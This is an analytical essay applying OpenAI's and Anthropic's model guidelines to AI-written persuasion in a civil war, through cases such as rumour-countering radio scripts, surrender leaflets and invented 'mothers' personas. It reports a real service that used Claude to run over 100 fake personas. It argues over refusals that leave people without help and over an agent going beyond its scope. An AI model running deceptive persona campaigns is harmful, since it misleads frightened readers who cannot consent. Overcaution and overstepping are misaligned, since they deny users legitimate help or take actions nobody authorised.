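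In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 invented personas. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. None of the posts went viral, but the accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. The service closely resembles the forty "local mothers", except that it worked for clients rather than for one side in a war.

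One conversation rarely reveals an operation like that. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who approached American men in medical jobs by replying to their posts about golf. A request for a friendly reply about golf looks innocent, as does a request for one mother's plea, and investigators can detect an operation behind either only by comparing many messages, accounts and targets.

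Companies also can't enforce their rules on a model that someone has downloaded. Meta's rules for Llama 3 forbid presenting its output as human-written, yet in the main experiment on X, researchers sent Llama 3's replies from accounts that posed as ordinary users. An army with its own servers can do the same on a larger scale. Refusals and bans by the big companies are therefore useful because they make deception slower and more expensive, but they don't prevent it.

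Models don't always follow their rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company's models don't yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that measure the gap.

### A radio editor and a UN mission

If a local radio editor asks for a script against the river rumour, both companies' texts favour helping. The script is for everyone in range of the station, and OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions and never to question users about their intent to decide whether to refuse.

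The model doesn't know whether the herders have guns, but it can ask the editor what the station has confirmed, because that question is about the facts and not his motives. If the station has confirmed nothing, the script should say so, name the people the station is trying to contact and give the time of the next bulletin.

Suppose he insists on including "Nobody is coming, go to bed." Under OpenAI's rules, an explicit instruction can override the model's default of not misleading people. But models should also avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it were wrong. That is a root rule, which has more authority than his instruction, so the model should leave the line out and explain why. OpenAI gives no example of this kind, and its examples of dangerous advice involve chainsaws and kitchen knives.

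A UN mission wants 50,000 replies, each labelled as AI-written and tailored to its reader. The labels take care of disclosure, and volume alone doesn't rule the request out because the red line concerns scaled *manipulation*. Whether the request is acceptable depends mostly on what "tailored" means. People in two villages who ask whether the clinic road is open need different answers, and giving them those answers exploits nobody. OpenAI's political rule forbids using a man's age, ethnic group and the death of his brother to change his view of a peace deal. Many requests will fall between these two cases, and neither company sets a limit on volume or defines "political" for a place where the main political question is whether to trust the neighbours.

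The mission should prefer a smaller set of replies anyway. A local reviewer who spent one minute on each of 50,000 replies would need 833 hours, or about 104 working days. If the model instead drafted 40 answers to the most common questions, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under seven hours. Software could then match the approved answers to incoming questions.

### Two requests from one army

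An army wants leaflets that tell enemy fighters how to surrender, and says they are entirely true. Such leaflets are lawful and may save lives on both sides. But an officer who used an ordinary ChatGPT account to write them would probably breach OpenAI's usage policy, because the company wants to approve national security work first.

Even with that approval, the leaflet makes a promise that only the army can keep. "We'll treat you as prisoners" becomes false if the soldiers at the crossing never get the order. Neither company's text covers a claim whose truth depends on what the requester does next. A model could reasonably write the leaflet and specify the place, the hours, the signal to use, the treatment of the wounded and the commander responsible. It should also tell the officer not to distribute anything until the units at the crossing have their orders. Specific commitments wouldn't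 hurt an army that intends to honor them, but they would be written evidence of a war crime if it were planning an ambush.

If the same army asks the model to write as forty invented mothers, OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies both forbid it, but OpenAI's instructions to the model itself are less clear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to call itself Fred and to deflect questions about which company's technology it runs on. The model should comply, and OpenAI leaves harmful deception to its usage policies. The better grounds for refusing the army are OpenAI's red line on scaled manipulation and, if keeping young men out of a raid counts as political, its rule against targeting a demographic group. Claude should decide based on the likely harm to the readers, who are frightened, haven't consented, and can't find out who is writing to them.

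The army could also hide its purpose and ask for one monologue at a time, each by a mother who begs her son to stay at home. A playwright might ask for the same thing, and refusing both would make the model much less useful to writers. Since the model can't tell the two requests apart, the company has to rely on monitoring to catch the army.

If the officer is open about his plan, he may plead that thousands will die without the mothers. OpenAI anticipates almost this plea and tells models not to let it change how they interpret the higher rules. That is right, because any army can easily make the plea, whether or not it is true. But the model will then also refuse in the rare case when it is true.

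### A young man about to join a militia

OpenAI's instruction to discourage without lecturing is good advice, but the company's own example doesn't follow it very well. In the example, a user says he has been thinking of joining ISIS because its members say they defend traditions. The sample answer lists governments and organisations that class ISIS as terrorist, warns him about the law and suggests talking to someone he trusts. It reads like a lecture and doesn't address the only reason he gave for wanting to join.

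The dialogue experiments suggest starting with that reason, since models changed people's minds by responding to what each person believed. A model could ask the young man what he hopes to protect, whether he knows anyone who has left the militia, and what happened to them. No experiment has shown that this reduces support for violence, but he might at least continue the conversation.

"Militia" is also a much broader word than "ISIS". It can mean men who guard their village at night, a government-paid force, or a gang that burns camps. OpenAI's rule on extremism concerns agendas that promote violence, and Anthropic's concern for autonomy gives weight to an adult's own choice, but neither settles how a model should respond to a man deciding whether to join a village guard. If the militia only guards the village, the model can help him think about the risks and leave the choice to him. If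 he says they will attack the camp tomorrow, the model should clearly urge him not to go.

A model should not report a user on its own initiative. But OpenAI monitors for violations of its policies and, after a person has reviewed the case, may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to law enforcement. This is easy to defend in a peaceful country, but in a civil war the police may belong to the other side, and a referral could lead to the user's torture or a raid on his family's house. The Model Spec has no separate rule for countries at war. A company that operates in one needs such a rule, and users should know about it before they confide in a chatbot.

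### An agent with no instruction to reply

In the last case, nobody asks for counter-speech. An AI agent runs a farming cooperative's social media account, posting prices and answering questions about seed. It finds a comment that says "Cross the river now and burn them out," and it has no instructions for dealing with incitement.

OpenAI says its models must stay within the scope they have agreed with the user, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, and must not act as enforcers of law or morality. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own. Anthropic likewise asks Claude to take more responsibility for the harm it causes than for preventing harm that nobody has asked it to address.

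So the agent should alert the cooperative and not reply. OpenAI also has a root rule that models should try to prevent imminent harm, but its examples are warnings to the user, such as that the scaffolding above him looks unsteady. When two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.

That default looks terrible if the manager is asleep and the attack is at dawn. But agents that reply whenever they see incitement would be easy to exploit. Someone could spread alarm through a whole district by posting a fake call to attack and letting hundreds of accounts deny it. The accounts' owners would learn only afterwards that their agents had taken a public position in a war on their behalf.

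The cooperative can solve much of this in advance. For example, it could let the agent hide any comment that calls for an attack, post one approved sentence saying that nobody has confirmed the report, and phone two named people until one answers. The agent could then act quickly without having to make up a policy on the spot.

### What the model can't check

In five of the six cases, the model has only the requester's word for who they are, and a militia's press officer could easily claim to work for the UN mission. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, how they will use the text, or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

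Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Let *m* be the share who would misuse the text, *B* the benefit of helping an honest person and *H* the harm of helping a dishonest one. Helping does more good than harm on average if

$$m < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

*B* and *H* should include only the good and harm that the model adds to what people could do without it. For the radio script, a dishonest user gains little from the model, because anyone can write a false denial. If *H* is no larger than *B*, helping is worthwhile as long as fewer than half the requesters are dishonest. If misuse does 20 times as much harm as honest use does good, the limit on dishonest requesters falls to just under 5%. For invented mothers, the harm is large, and even a well-meaning requester plans to deceive people.

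Nobody knows *m*, and in a war it can change overnight, so it helps to write texts that remain fairly safe even if someone tries to misuse them. A bulletin that gives its source, the time it was last checked and a phone number to call is poorly suited to deception. A liar can delete those details, but that takes some work, and readers who are used to seeing them may notice that they are missing.

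Identity is easier to check outside the conversation. An AI company can vet a UN mission, sign a contract, agree on limits and pass them to the model in instructions that ordinary users can't write. But vetting favours large organisations. A schoolteacher won't have a contract with an AI company, so low-risk help has to be available without proof of identity.

### Should a model treat both sides alike?

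Both companies want models to be balanced on questions that are really in dispute and to answer plainly where the evidence is clear. OpenAI explicitly tells models to say that genocide is wrong. Neither company wants a model to describe a documented massacre as one view among several just because one side denies it. Whether a model should give both sides the same help is a harder question.

Helping recognised governments and refusing armed groups works in the case of ISIS, but in Rwanda in 1994 it would have meant helping the government that was organising the genocide and refusing the rebels who ended it. OpenAI's rule against aiding violent extremists pushes models towards this approach, and its sample answers on ISIS rely on official designations. Many governments, however, call every armed opponent a terrorist.

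A model should judge a request by what the text asks people to do. For example, it should help both a farmers' militia and a herders' militia tell their own men to spare women and children, and refuse to write a broadcast for either that calls the other side vermin. One check is to swap the names of the two sides in a request and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the facts should justify the difference, for instance that one militia burned a camp last week and is now asking where the survivors have gone.

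A rule applied equally to everyone can still favour one side. An army has press officers and translators, while the herders may share a few phones. If a model writes Swahili well and Orma badly, it gives more help to people who are comfortable writing in Swahili. The companies' rules on balance cover the content of an answer, so they don't address this difference in quality.

### Three policies for a developer

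**Models should help readily, because refusals lead to deaths.** OpenAI comes close to this view for individual requests, since it wants models to refuse only when a rule requires it and regards avoiding a divisive topic as a kind of agenda. The International Panel on the Information Environment's review of AI and peacebuilding is also fairly close. When a model refuses, the rumour keeps spreading unanswered. Suppose a good script prevents an attack in one case out of a hundred, and an average attack kills ten people. Refusing a thousand radio editors would then result in a hundred deaths.

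Nobody has measured the one-in-a-hundred figure. If one script in fifty also persuaded a village to drop its guard before a real attack, the same thousand scripts would lead to two hundred deaths and save a hundred lives. The case for helping readily is therefore much stronger for messages that don't encourage people to lower their guard.

**A model should refuse mass persuasion because it can reach so many people.** Anthropic's concern about Claude's influence on society supports this, and the OSCE's brief on violent extremism is even more cautious, though neither rules out every large campaign. One model can repeat the same mistake in every village. Anyone who later takes control of a system that can calm a whole district could also use it to stir up the district, just by changing its instructions.

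But mass persuasion is hard to define. If 50,000 schoolteachers each ask for one reply, the model writes as many replies as it would for the UN mission, but a different person reads each one first and can decide not to send it. Those separate decisions protect people more than a limit on the number of texts would. Refusing all mass persuasion would also rule out a single broadcast to 50,000 people, which is how the radio stations reached the LRA's fighters.

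**Help only people from the affected community, and leave them as the authors.** The Ethiopian fact-checkers Chala interviewed work roughly this way. Rieger and Haim's argument that human speakers make counter-speech authentic also supports this approach, although none of these people propose that models turn outsiders away. Local authors know the place, suffer the consequences of a mistake and have to face their neighbours afterwards.

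Belonging to the community doesn't guarantee good intentions, however. Nearly everyone who broadcast on RTLM was Rwandan. A model also can't check where someone lives, and a strict rule would exclude refugees abroad and a UN station that may be the only one both sides listen to.

Authorship is easier to judge than membership, because the request usually shows whether the person already has something to say. If an editor in Nairobi has notes from two phone calls to the camp, a model can help her tell the village what she learned, in Pokomo. A man in the village who asks for "something to calm everyone down" doesn't have a message yet, so a model can help him most by working out with him whom to call.
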